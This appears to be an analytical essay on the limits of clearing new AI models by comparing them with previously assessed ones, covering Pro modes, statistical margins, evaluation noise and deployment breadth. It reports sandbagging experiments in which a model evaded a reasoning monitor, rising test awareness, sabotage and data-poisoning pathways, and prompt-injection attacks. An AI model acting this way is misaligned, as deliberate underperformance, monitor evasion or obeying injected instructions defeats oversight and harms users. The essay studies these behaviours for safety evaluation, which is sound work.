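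The practice got worse and then improved in 2026. In March, OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Pro together, with a system card that covers only GPT-5.4 Thinking. In April, in the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI again used the standard model's results as strong proxies for Pro's, but promised to test Pro separately where the extra computation could materially affect the risk. The results justify the separate tests. On a set of biochemistry questions, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 30.97%, GPT-5.5 scored 32.32% and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 39.26%. Switching on Pro added 6.9 points, about five times the gain from GPT-5.4 Thinking to GPT-5.5.

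OpenAI had decided beforehand that a jump of 30 points would call for further investigation, and even GPT-5.5 Pro's gain of 8.3 points was far smaller. But that gain was measured against GPT-5.4 Thinking, a model in its standard mode. A fair comparison would be with GPT-5.4 Pro, but OpenAI's table has no score for it. Some of the 8.3-point gain may already have been available to customers in March.

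GPT-5.5 Pro also scored above OpenAI's expert baseline on the know-how questions, while the standard GPT-5.5 scored below it when OpenAI left out refusals. Pro scored 81.67% against a baseline of 80%, which is 49 correct answers out of 60 against 48. The difference is only one question, but OpenAI uses such baselines as warning signs, and a developer that tested only the standard mode would have missed this warning.

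### Whether a safe model makes every add-on safe

Critics of the GPT-5.4 release cited its predecessor, GPT-5.2 Pro, which OpenAI had also released without its own safety report. Outside researchers meant to run GPT-5.2 Thinking on LAB-Bench, a set of biology research questions, but ran GPT-5.2 Pro by mistake, at a cost of about $6,000, and noticed a marked improvement. On questions about reading scientific figures, Pro scored 78.3% without tools, about the same as Claude Opus 4.6 with tools. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 eight weeks after OpenAI released GPT-5.2 Pro. The critics concluded that one of the strongest models in the world for biology had been on sale for about two months with no public safety results.

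Reading figures is very different from making a weapon, and matching a rival's model doesn't show how much the Pro mode added. The critics also thought GPT-5.4 Pro was highly unlikely to pose a catastrophic risk, largely because OpenAI's safeguards still applied, and they could not rule out that OpenAI had tested it privately. They objected to the loss of public evidence about the strongest systems.

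A good reply is that anyone with access to the standard model can imitate Pro by asking the same question many times and having a model choose the best answer. A developer should therefore release a model only if it is safe whatever software people put around it. If OpenAI has properly established that GPT-5.4 Thinking is safe in this sense, then GPT-5.4 Pro is safe too, because Pro is one of the things a user could have built.

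The logic is right, but it puts a heavy demand on the original tests. Suppose the standard model answers a question correctly with probability p, and that a selector choosing among n attempts finds a correct one, when there is one, with probability q. Ignoring the differences between questions, the combined system succeeds with probability

q × (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ).

With p = 0.2, n = 10 and a perfect selector, the success rate is 89%. With a selector that is right only 70% of the time, it is still 62%. A test that gave the standard model one attempt would have recorded only 20%. The conclusion about the standard model applies to Pro only if the testers used about as much effort as Pro does, or if the standard model was so far below the threshold that the extra effort could not matter.

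Some of OpenAI's tests meet this demand. In its capture-the-flag hacking challenges, a model has to find a hidden string of text, and OpenAI gives credit if any of 12 attempts succeeds. This is equivalent to a perfect selector with n = 12, which is more generous than a real Pro mode that has to guess which of its attempts is best, so a low score is good evidence that Pro would also score low. OpenAI also used very large budgets to check whether GPT-5.5 had reached Critical, the level above High, in hacking. The model ran for days on many parallel lines of investigation but did not produce a complete working attack on the hardened software it was given.

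The reply is weaker for biology. When a model answers a question about a failed laboratory procedure, no hidden string confirms that the answer is right, and the score usually reflects a typical answer rather than the best of many. Biology is also where OpenAI's figures show Pro making a real difference. Not retesting Pro was less serious for GPT-5.4 than for o3, because OpenAI already treated the standard GPT-5.4 as High in both biology and hacking and applied the matching safeguards. A retest could have changed the verdict only by raising it to Critical, or to High in automating AI research, where OpenAI had put the standard model below the threshold.

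The most efficient solution is to test the standard model once, with at least as much effort as the most powerful mode the developer plans to sell. That result would cover every mode, including those that users build themselves. If the developer later adds a more powerful mode, it has to test again at that level. The question will come up again, because OpenAI also planned a Pro version of GPT-6 Astra (The Next Web, 2026).

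### Results from a different checkpoint

A developer can also apply results from a checkpoint, a version saved earlier in training, to the released model. When OpenAI released o1 in December 2024, readers noticed that it did worse than the earlier o1-preview on some tests in its system card. An OpenAI employee explained on social media that the company had run the dangerous capability tests on an earlier checkpoint that was worse at following instructions, and that the released model was better. He said the company had done this because of the pace of releases. Mowshowitz asked OpenAI which results applied to the released model and had received no substantive answer two days later.

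OpenAI relied on tests of a less capable version to conclude that its released model was below the thresholds. Those tests could show only that the weaker version was below them. It may have been far enough below that the released model was too, but readers could not judge that without knowing how much the two versions differed.

OpenAI was clearer with its next reasoning model. The *o3-mini System Card* lists two checkpoints, one near-final and one released, and specifies which results belong to which. The company judged that the red-teaming and two experiments on persuading people remained valid for the released model, which differed by small improvements from later training. It ran all other tests on the released model. Developers should at least run an automated comparison of the two versions, as Anthropic did for Mythos Preview, because late training can improve skills that the tests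 depend on, such as following instructions.

### Models that recognise a test or hold back

A model might also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging, if its training has given it a reason to score low. In a comparison, sandbagging by the new model is the dangerous case. If both models would score 70 at full effort and the new one holds back six points, it scores 64 and appears safely weaker. Sandbagging by the reference model would make the comparison stricter and the original verdict more lenient, as the faulty grading script for Mythos Preview did.

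Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, checks whether a model underperforms on purpose by asking it the same questions in two versions of a test. In only one version, the model learns that a high score would have consequences it has reason to avoid. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored six points lower in that version, but only when Apollo had given it an explicit goal that a high score would harm. GPT-5.5 answered every question correctly in both versions, and in a related test it scored 99.6% despite an incentive to stay below 50%.

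These results are reassuring, but the models often notice that they are being tested. In the related test, GPT-5.5's written reasoning showed at least moderate awareness of being tested in 52% of the samples where it had an incentive to score low, and in none of the samples where it had no such incentive. In some samples, it named the kind of test. If a model performs honestly because it recognizes a test of honesty, its results don't show how it would behave outside such tests.

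Models' awareness that they are being tested seems to be rising. In Apollo's tests for GPT-5.5, 22.1% of the model's samples showed this awareness, compared with 17.3% for a pre-release version of GPT-5.4 and 11.7% for one of GPT-5.3 Codex. In later tests at the same reasoning setting, the figure was 27.7% for GPT-5.5 and 41.1% for GPT-6 Astra, rising to 50.6% at Astra's maximum setting. The rate depends on the tests, as GPT-5.5's two figures show, but the newest model had the highest rate in each round. Awareness alone does not lower a score, but if models ever begin to hold back when they recognise a test, the newer model in a comparison will usually have more opportunities to do so.

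Developers can check for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, by reading a model's reasoning, and until recently this worked well. OpenAI tested the method by instructing Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol to do badly on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge. Both models' accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%, a larger difference than the ten-point gap between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview on virology questions. OpenAI then had another model read their reasoning to identify the deliberate mistakes. When Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol were also told to avoid detection, this second model caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's deliberate mistakes but fewer than 11% of Astra's. On a programming test, it caught none of Astra's. OpenAI's ordinary monitoring system, which also sees the model's actions, caught almost nothing on WMDP for either model.

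OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". The experiment tested what Astra can do when told to, so it is not evidence that Astra does this unprompted. When OpenAI told the model only that someone was monitoring its reasoning, it did not hide its sandbagging. Still, a developer can no longer treat reasoning that shows no sign of sandbagging as proof that a low score reflects the model's real ability.

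Testers can also check for withheld ability without reading the model's reasoning. They can train a copy of the model on correct answers to similar problems, which should recover much of any ability it is withholding. They can look for odd patterns, such as solving hard items but missing easy ones. They can also compare test scores with ordinary use. A model that writes excellent laboratory software for customers should not be mediocre at the same work in a test. None of these checks is conclusive, and a careful developer would use all of them on a new model whose score is surprisingly low.

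### Testing the old model again

To compare two models fairly, a developer should rerun the reference model with today's best methods rather than reuse the score from its old system card, because the tests, scaffolds and graders have usually changed since then. OpenAI warns in the Astra card that scores from earlier cards are generally not directly comparable with its latest ones. One of its hacking benchmarks gave slightly higher scores across the board after OpenAI changed the scoring and the software that runs it. A developer that ran only the new model on the updated benchmark would have mistaken that increase for a gain in ability.

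The rerun should use the same tests, grader, tools and budget for both models, and treat refusals the same way. Testers should also have about as much time to adapt the scaffold to one model as to the other. Otherwise the newest model, which the developer's staff use every day, will tend to get the best-adapted set-up. That makes the new model look stronger, so the comparison errs toward caution. The opposite error is more likely just before a launch, when testers have had months to learn the old model and a few days to learn the new one.

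Rerunning the reference model with today's methods can raise doubts about its original assessment. Suppose the reference scored 60 when a developer fully assessed it a year ago. With today's methods it scores 70 and the new model scores 68, so the new model is no more capable and the comparison succeeds. But a year ago the experts judged a system that performed at 60, and attackers can now get 70 out of the same model, so the old verdict may be out of date.

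A developer therefore needs to check that the new model scores no higher than the reference under the same modern conditions, and that the reference does not score much higher now than when the experts judged it. If the second check fails, the developer should repeat some of the human testing on whichever of the two models is stronger.

Cost is rarely a good reason not to rerun the reference model on automated tests. GPT-6 Astra's list prices are $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, so one attempt that used all 100 million tokens allowed on the UK Institute's simulated networks would cost between $1,000 and $5,000. Ten attempts each for two models would cost at most $100,000, and a developer pays less than list price to run its own model. Rerunning the reference model in an uplift trial is much harder because it takes new participants who have not seen the task,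 and developers usually rely on the comparison to avoid recruiting participants.

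## Random variation in scores and the size of an acceptable difference

Even if a developer reruns the reference model with today's methods and tests the new model with the same tools, budget and care, the two scores will differ partly by luck. A model may solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next, and a different set of equally good questions would have given a different average. The third premise of the comparison argument therefore also requires scores precise enough to compare.

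### Why finding no difference proves little

Take two models that each score 50% on a test of 100 questions. They look equally able, but the standard error, the typical size of a chance error, is large. For a model that succeeds at a rate p on n questions, it is √(p(1−p)/n), which is 5 points here. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.25/100 + 0.25/100) ≈ 0.071, or 7.1 points.

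A developer worries only that the new model is better, so a one-sided limit is enough. At 95% confidence, that limit is 1.645 × 7.1 ≈ 11.6 points. If the two models score the same, the developer still cannot rule out that the new one is up to 11.6 points better.

A common shortcut is to treat the two models as equal if the new model's lead is not statistically significant. With 100 questions, this allows any observed lead of up to 11.6 points, and a model that is truly 10 points better would pass as equal about 59% of the time. That rate rises to 83% with 25 questions and falls to about 0.2% with 1,000, so a developer who wants the comparison to succeed benefits from using a small test. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers and computer scientists, warns against inferring equality from a non-significant result, because such a result is consistent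 with both equal performance and a test too small to detect a difference.

### The test that drug regulators use

Drug companies have a similar problem when an effective treatment exists and giving patients a placebo would be unethical. They run a non-inferiority trial, which tries to show that the new drug is not much worse than the existing one. FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) explains the method. The company chooses a margin M in advance, and the analysis starts by assuming that the new drug is worse by M or more. To reject that assumption, the company has to show that the upper end of the confidence interval for how much worse the new drug is falls below M.

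For dangerous abilities the test runs the other way, and the developer has to show that the new model is not much *better*. The starting assumption is that the new model leads by M or more, and the developer can reject it only if

observed lead + 1.645 × standard error < M.

A small test now hurts the developer, because its wide interval seldom fits under the margin. With 100 questions and M set at 11.6 points, a model that is truly 10 points better would pass about 8% of the time, compared with 59% under the shortcut. The FDA normally uses the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval, which is stricter and would raise the limit in the example from 11.6 to 13.9 points.

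The cost of this protection is a much larger test. If the models are truly equal and the developer wants an 80% chance of proving that the new one is less than M better, each model must answer

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2p(1−p) / M²

questions. For a margin of 3 points and scores near 50%, that is about 3,400 questions per model.

The European Medicines Agency applies the same method to side effects, which are closer to the AI case, while the FDA leaves safety comparisons out of its guidance. EMA's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) defines a treatment's safety as non-inferior if the treatment does not raise the risk of an adverse reaction by an unacceptable amount. The agency expects companies to justify the margin as an acceptable increase in risk and to fix it before the trial. If no trial of a feasible size can rule out a difference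 that matters, EMA wants the company to say so instead of choosing "an arbitrary achievable margin". A test of 100 hard questions can usually rule out a 20-point gain but not a 3-point one, so AI developers will often be tempted to choose a margin because their test can meet it.

Regulators choose the margin by estimating how much better the existing drug is than a placebo and allowing the new drug to lose only part of that benefit. In EMA's example, the benefit lies between 10 and 16 points, so a margin of 4 preserves at least 60% of it ((10 − 4)/10). For an AI model, the distance between the reference model and the danger level takes the place of the benefit. If a full assessment had placed the reference 10 to 16 points below that level, a margin of 4 would use up at most 40% of the distance. But nobody has located a capability threshold on a benchmark's scale this precisely. Anthropic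 gave up its old sixfold buffer for a similar reason.

Stating any margin would improve on common practice. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) examined 16 sources claiming that a compressed model, a smaller version of another, performs as well as the original. None had set a numerical margin beforehand. Ten used only words such as "negligible" or "matches", and the other six cited a result they had already measured. Readers therefore had no preset standard against which to check the claims.

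A stated margin can still be too wide for some uses. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of models that make decisions, set a 2-point margin in advance for comparing accuracy, the smallest its comparisons had enough data to support. The paper recommends a smaller margin where a wrong action would have very serious consequences. This applies to a developer assessing weapons risk, who would need more data to use a smaller margin.

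### Testing both models on the same questions

Developers can narrow the interval without writing new questions by giving both models the same ones and analysing the difference between their scores on each question. Evan Miller recommended this for language models in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024). The method works because a hard question usually lowers both models' scores, so some of the random variation from the choice of questions cancels out.

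For two models with equal scores, the standard error of the difference is √(d/n), where n is the number of questions and d is the share that exactly one model gets right. If their successes were unrelated, two models scoring 50% on 100 questions would differ on half of them, and the standard error would again be 7.1 points. If they differ on only a quarter, the standard error falls to 5 points and the limit falls from 11.6 to 8.2 points.

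A quarter is a realistic figure. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than a hundred thousand pairs of models and found that on most benchmarks the variance of the paired difference is close to p(1−p), half the value for separate sets of questions. The table applies this rule to models that score about 50% and are truly equal, with an 80% chance of proving them equal.

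| Largest gain to rule out | Questions per model, separate sets | Questions per model, same set |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 310 | 155 |
| 5 points | 1,240 | 620 |
| 3 points | 3,430 | 1,720 |
| 2 points | 7,730 | 3,860 |
| 1 point | 30,900 | 15,500 |

Developers can narrow the interval further by asking each question several times and averaging the scores. Wang illustrates this with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. For models scoring about 50%, a gap has to reach 11 points to be significant without pairing or averaging. Either method alone reduces this to 8 points, and the two together reduce it to between 2 and 4.

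A developer can do this only if it has both models' answers to each question. Averages copied from an old system card are not enough, which is another reason to rerun the reference model. Rewording a question adds less information than writing a new one, because a model tends to get both versions right or both wrong. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) therefore treats each question and its paraphrases as one unit when estimating the error.

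### Several tests and the Code's margin of error

The European Code's condition on scores covers every relevant benchmark. Suppose that there are five, that the two models are equally able, and that their scores vary independently. The new model has about an even chance of scoring lower on each test, so it scores lower on all five only about 3% of the time (1/2⁵). Ties, or tests on which the same model tends to do well, would raise that figure. Even so, nearly all models exactly as able as the reference would fail if "lower than or equal" were applied literally to every test, so whether they pass depends on the phrase that follows, "within a negligible margin of error".

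One response is to widen the tolerance until equal models usually pass. With 100 separate questions per test, the tolerance on each test must be an observed lead of about 16.4 points for an equal model to pass all five tests 95% of the time. A model that was 10 points better on one dangerous skill and equal on the other four would then pass about 78% of the time. With 3,400 questions per test, the tolerance falls to 2.8 points.

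The phrase could mean whatever error the test has, in which case a tiny benchmark allows a large lead and developers have a reason to prefer one. It could also mean that the error must itself be negligible, in which case a tiny benchmark cannot support the comparison. The second reading fits better with the safety margin that the European Commission also requires.

A non-inferiority test can satisfy both requirements. M is the increase in ability that the developer has justified as negligible, and the safety margin is the allowance for error that it subtracts:

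new score ≤ reference score + M − 1.645 × standard error.

If the acceptable difference M is 3 points and both models answer the same 100 questions, the new model must score at least 5.2 points below the reference. With 1,720 questions, it may score up to 1 point above. The Code doesn't prescribe this formula, but using it would turn two vague requirements into something the AI Office could check.

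Requiring a model to pass all five tests does not call for a stricter confidence level. A model that is M or more ahead on any one test has at most a 5% chance of passing that test, and so at most a 5% chance of passing all five. But a model that is truly equal must also pass all five. To give it an 80% chance of doing so, the developer needs about 3,100 shared questions on each test, compared with 1,720 for a single test.

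Tests of dangerous knowledge have few questions. OpenAI's set on practical biology has 60, and with scores near 50%, a new model would have to score about 8 points below the reference to pass with a 3-point margin. A clearly weaker model could do that, but for a model close to the reference, the developer has to write many more questions, defend a wider margin on grounds of risk, or do the full assessment.

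### Where the variation comes from

These calculations assume that a score varies only because of which questions are chosen and whether the model succeeds on each one. The grader and the computers that run the test also add variation, and runs differ more when tasks are long.

The choice of questions affects scores even on large benchmarks. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for comparing evaluations, reanalysed a public comparison of several models and found that a third of the gaps between models ranked next to each other were not significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) traced about 80% of the variance in one model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, to differences between questions.

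Messing found that repeating each MMLU question three times was a poor use of the budget, while Wang recommends averaging over repeated answers. The two results are compatible. Messing was estimating a single score, where most of the random variation comes from differences in question difficulty. In a paired comparison, much of that variation cancels, and what remains is mostly variation between a model's answers to the same question.

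That second kind of variation is large when an agent, a model working through many steps with tools, carries out a long task. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three models, each with two scaffolds, on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. They ran each set-up ten times at each of two settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next word, for 60,000 attempts in all. The score of the same set-up varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points across its ten runs.

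Setting the temperature to zero, which should in theory make a model repeat itself exactly, did not remove the variation. In one case, two runs of the same model were identical for 93 tokens and then diverged by a few words. One run searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and solved the problem. Such small differences can grow over a long task, so tests of agents probably need more repeated runs than tests with short answers.

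Bjarnason and colleagues measured a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points. They calculate that, with this spread, detecting a 2-point improvement takes about 9 runs per agent and detecting a 1-point improvement takes about 36. By the formula above, ruling out gains of the same sizes takes slightly fewer runs, about 7 and 28. All these runs use the same 500 problems, so they do not account for variation due to the choice of problems.

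Other benchmarks need more runs. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026), a study of methods that improve agents automatically, calculated how many independent runs of each method it takes to identify a gap of a given size. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests agents on difficult command-line tasks, a 6.6-point gap takes 6 runs, a 3.4-point gap takes 23, and a 1.2-point gap takes 181. On SpreadsheetBench, the smallest gap takes 33 runs. These gaps come from improvements reported in nine earlier papers.

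*Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) has the most thorough measurement of random variation on a single long task. An agent had to improve a program that predicts flight delays, and the researchers scored the program on a million flights the agent had not seen. They ran each of six combinations of agent software and model 52 times. When they compared three runs of one combination with three of another, the weaker one scored higher between 28% and 44% of the time.

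They then switched to a larger model from the same family. It was clearly better on average, by 0.0091 on a measure where the typical spread between identical runs was 0.0107. But when each model was run once, the smaller model still won 28% of the time. A developer that ran each model once and cleared the new one if its score was lower than or equal to the tested one's would therefore have cleared the larger model 28% of the time.

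A few unusual runs can also distort a comparison. Ten of the 312 runs in the main experiment broke the task's data rules, including the seven with the highest scores. If a developer compares each model's best run, or removes rule-breaking runs for only one of the models, the result may depend more on cheating than on ability.

The judges are a third source of variation, because many evaluations use another AI model to mark the answers. Messing studied 141 responses from a safety benchmark, marked by three AI judges. Differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, and disagreements about particular responses for another 16.7%. Changing the wording of the instructions made almost no difference. The usual standard errors leave out these sources of variation. In his applications they were 53% to 70% too small, so the true ones were roughly two to three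 times as large.

Adding questions does not remove error caused by the judge. Using the same judge for both models removes some of it, since a harsh judge is harsh to both, but not the error from a judge preferring one model's style. For example, Mythos 5 lost marks on virology for writing shorter answers than its predecessor. Messing's calculations suggest using several judges. Three judges and three versions of the instructions would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Going to five versions and eight repetitions would cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost.

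The fourth source of variation is the computing set-up. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* ran the same Claude model with the same scaffold on Terminal-Bench 2.0, changing only the computing resources. The best-resourced set-up scored 6 points higher than the most restricted one. Under strict limits, a brief surge in memory use could end an attempt that might have succeeded. With up to three times the recommended resources, fewer attempts crashed but scores hardly changed. Beyond that, agents began to solve tasks with methods that needed more memory, which made the test easier.

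The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory added 1.54 points. Anthropic advises scepticism about gaps of less than 3 points on agent benchmarks unless the set-ups match. Its engineers also noticed scores changing with the time of day, probably because of server traffic, but had not measured this formally.

Benchmark maintainers have started to reduce this noise. The Terminal-Bench team gave every task in version 4.0 an 8-hour limit and recalibrated its processors and memory. It also removed tasks that all the latest models solved five times out of five. Users can now tell from the version number whether a change requires new runs, new grading of old answers, or neither, which helps developers decide whether they can reuse a reference model's score.

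Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in *Benchmarks as Software*, found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Fixing them raised scores by up to 12 points but left the order of 19 agents almost unchanged, with a rank correlation of 0.958. A flawed benchmark can therefore still compare models if the developer runs the same version on both. But the high correlation mostly reflects agents whose scores are far apart, and a comparison argument usually concerns two models with similar scores.

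### Eight attempts per model

Developers often use far fewer runs than these studies recommend. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), on two coding models, describes running each agent benchmark four times and averaging the scores. If the spread is 1.5 points, four runs per model can detect a gap of about 3 points. *EvoWeb* (2026), a benchmark for building web applications, ran each closed model three times. Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 each varied by about 0.025 between runs, but their scores differed by only 0.001.

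Anthropic used eight attempts per model for the RNA test in its Opus 4.8 comparison, and eight per condition for the capsid test. If s is the standard deviation between attempts, the standard error of the difference between two averages of eight is s × √(2/8), or half of s. With a correction for the small sample, a tie between the two models would rule out only a true lead of more than about 0.88 s. The larger model in the flight-delay study led by about 0.85 s, so a tie over eight attempts each would not exclude an upgrade of that size. To have an 80% chance of ruling out a lead of half a standard deviation when the models are equal, a developer would need about 50 attempts per model.

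Eight attempts at one task also do not show how the models would do on a different task of the same kind. Opus 4.8's lead in predicting RNA scores is a little more convincing because it led again when both models received reports from earlier attempts, but both conditions used the same task. Readers cannot work out the spread of the original scores from Anthropic's chart, because it leaves out attempts that fell below the human median.

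Computing time explains part of this. A capsid attempt can take up to 24 hours on a high-end graphics processor, so a total of 40 attempts across the five conditions could use 960 processor-hours per model, and 50 attempts per condition could use up to 6,000. That is a lot for a university laboratory, but modest for a company that trains frontier models and is using the result to avoid weeks of expert work.

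A developer can check its comparison method before relying on it by comparing a model with itself. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* compares two samples from the same model, so any difference between them must be due to chance. A developer could split the reference model's runs into two groups, treat one as the "new" model, and see how often its rule clears that group. If the rule often fails it, the test is too noisy for the chosen margin.

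The comparison should also check whether the test can detect a real difference. Drug regulators call this assay sensitivity, and the EMA warns that a trial without it makes two treatments look more alike than they are. Although poor testing makes it harder to show that a drug is better, it makes it easier to show that the drug is no worse. Benchmarks have the same problem. If broken tools cause half of all attempts to fail, a true 10-point lead shrinks to 5 points.

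Where ethics allow, EMA prefers a trial with a third group that receives a placebo. An AI developer can do the equivalent without ethical difficulty by also testing an older model that experts have found clearly weaker than the reference. If the benchmark does not show a difference between the older model and the reference, a tie between the reference and the new model is not evidence that they are equally capable.

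## Why equally capable models can differ in risk

The fourth premise of the comparison argument is that nothing else about the new model raises the risk. Capability benchmarks cannot test it, however many runs the developer pays for. Suppose a developer releases the same weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to a thousand vetted users and also to a million members of the public. The two releases tie on every benchmark because they are the same model. If each user independently has a one-in-a-million chance of causing serious harm with it, the chance that at least one of N users does so is

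1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)ᴺ,

which is about 0.1% for the thousand and 63% for the million. Vetting widens the gap further, because it also lowers the chance per user.

Anthropic did almost exactly this in June 2026. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 have identical weights, but Anthropic released Mythos 5 only to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, and Fable 5 to everyone. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes the Mythos 5 release as a collaboration with the US government. Anthropic put classifiers, separate AI systems that look for risky requests, in front of Fable 5. Requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry go to the weaker Opus 4.8 instead. The company also charged less than half the price of Mythos Preview, which lets more people use the model but would not affect any capability score.

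A few paragraphs of standing instructions can change how a model behaves without changing its weights. Anthropic tested Opus 4.8 in long conversations about suicide and self-harm. The model responded appropriately throughout in 58% of them when accessed directly, as developers' software would access it, and in 78% with the instructions Anthropic adds in its own app. The margins of error are 12 to 14 points, so the size of the gain is uncertain, but testing only the app would give a misleading picture of the model that other companies build on.

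### A few users for Mythos Preview, everyone for Opus 4.8

Mythos Preview went to about 150 organisations, according to TechSpot, and their staff and other early users reported more than 10,000 critical security flaws in their own systems. Attackers could use the same skill at finding flaws to break into those systems. Quartz reported in April that Anthropic planned to learn from general releases of weaker models before widely releasing a model of this class. Opus 4.7 was one of these weaker models, and Anthropic had held back its hacking ability in training. Opus 4.8 followed in May.

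The narrow release simplified Anthropic's analysis of misalignment, the risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions. In April Anthropic considered six ways Mythos Preview could do serious damage, all arising from the company's own use of the model. They included undermining safety research, planting hidden weaknesses in code, and corrupting the training data of later models. Anthropic left out harm through customers' use because few customers had access.

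Opus 4.8 was less capable, but its general release added two more pathways to the analysis. In one, the model undermines research at another company able to train frontier AI. In the other, it undermines decisions inside a major government, for instance by shaping the information that reaches officials or exploiting flaws in critical systems. Anthropic rated the strength of each reason for thinking these pathways unlikely.

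| Reason for expecting little harm | Other AI developers | Governments |
|---|---|---|
| The model has no consistent tendency to do this | Moderate | Moderate |
| Use is limited | Moderate: Anthropic's terms forbid it | Moderate: governments adopt new technology cautiously |
| Someone would notice | Weak | Weak |

The evidence is thinnest for the pathways that exist only because of wide access. The evidence on tendencies came mainly from tests in which the model worked for Anthropic. For other employers, the company relied on "a few very lightweight assessments" within its wider audit of the model's behaviour. Because it sees little of how governments use its models, it could not fully rule out that an adversary had planted a hidden trigger that only government work would set off.

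Terms of service are also a weak limit on use, since a company can ignore them. Twelve days later, Anthropic gave Fable 5 classifiers aimed at work such as building systems to train frontier models. Anthropic was concerned about the pace of AI development, not sabotage, but its reasoning applies to both. It noted that its terms already banned the work and that a technical block would also stop the companies most willing to break them.

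These two pathways also required a different reference model. Mythos Preview could serve as the upper limit for ability, but it had never been on general release, so it could not show how a widely available model behaves in other organisations. Anthropic therefore compared Opus 4.8 with Opus 4.7 and judged the gain in ability too small to raise these risks significantly. In June it compared the model behind Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 and reached the same conclusion, although the gain was much larger. Chaining comparisons between neighbouring releases in this way lets small increases add up. Anthropic limited this problem by writing a new analysis of the two pathways each time, but neither analysis includes much new evidence from the organisations concerned.

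A model's risk also depends on how much freedom users give it. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far but still judged it riskier than earlier models, partly because staff used it more autonomously. Anthropic's analysis is based on the point that sabotage requires both an attempt and a success. Suppose a new model is half as likely as its predecessor to attempt something harmful on any given task, but people let it do ten times as many tasks on its own. If the two models are equally able and equally monitored, the expected number of successful attempts is five times higher.

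### Safeguards can reverse the order of two models

Without safeguards, Opus 4.8 scored 78.8% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known software flaws, and Opus 4.7 scored 73.1%. With the default safeguards on, Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 scored 1.0% and Opus 4.7 scored 7.1%. So Opus 4.8 was less useful for an attack by an ordinary customer, despite being more capable. Security professionals can apply for an exemption from these safeguards, and for them Opus 4.8 is again the stronger model. A developer therefore has to compare the models separately for each group of users.

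Anyone who stole the weights would also be free of the safeguards. Anthropic thought a highly sophisticated state making a determined attempt could have a significant chance of accessing Mythos 5's biological abilities without the safeguards. The restrictions on Fable 5 do not change that risk. They do seem hard to bypass in normal use, since outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards across many kinds of request. But the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test.

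Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, is similarly important for the risk of large-scale manipulation. Anthropic had models run simulated campaigns to discourage voters, using versions trained not to refuse. Opus 4.8, supposedly the weaker model, met 73.3% of the criteria for success and Mythos Preview met 59.5%, though this was in only nine simulations. Opus 4.8's posts were hardly any better, but it was more persistent when the simulated platform suspended its accounts. The version that Anthropic released refused the task almost from the first turn, and any argument that Opus 4.8 adds no risk of this kind depends on it continuing to refuse.

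### Worse at resisting attacks, better at honesty

A model that works as an agent reads web pages, emails and files, which may contain instructions from someone other than the user. For example, an attacker might hide a line in an email telling the model to forward the user's private messages. This attack is called prompt injection, and it is most dangerous when the model can both see private data and act on the user's behalf. A more capable model is not necessarily better at resisting it.

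In May, Anthropic tested Opus 4.8 against attackers that adapt to the model's responses. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded when the models reasoned before acting.

| Test | Opus 4.7, no safeguards | Opus 4.8, no safeguards | Opus 4.7, safeguards | Opus 4.8, safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, single attempts | 2.3% | 7.0% | 0.4% | 2.1% |
| Coding, scenarios broken within 200 attempts | 60.0% | 57.5% | 25.0% | 37.5% |
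| Using a computer's screen, single attempts | 0.5% | 7.1% | 0.6% | 5.1% |
| Using a computer's screen, cases broken within 200 attempts | 7.1% | 50.0% | 14.3% | 57.1% |
| Web browser, single attempts | 40.0% | 31.5% | 4.2% | 0.5% |
| Web browser, scenarios broken within 10 attempts | 78.3% | 62.8% | 12.4% | 3.9% |

Anthropic says its safeguards close the gap between the two models in practice, but the figures support this only for browser use. With safeguards on, single attacks still succeeded about five times as often against Opus 4.8 as against Opus 4.7 in coding, and about eight times as often when the model was using a computer's screen. The browser comparison is also biased in favour of Opus 4.8, because professional attackers developed those attacks against Opus 4.7 and then reused them on the other models.

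The screen test has only 14 cases, so one case moves the 200-attempt figure by 7 points. But Opus 4.8 fell between Opus 4.7 and the older Sonnet 4.6 both on a separate benchmark and in a week-long contest for human attackers, so the decline is probably real. Anthropic argues that Opus 4.8 strikes a better balance because it mistakes harmless text for an attack less often. That may be a good trade for most customers, but it is a judgement about acceptable risk, which a capability comparison doesn't include.

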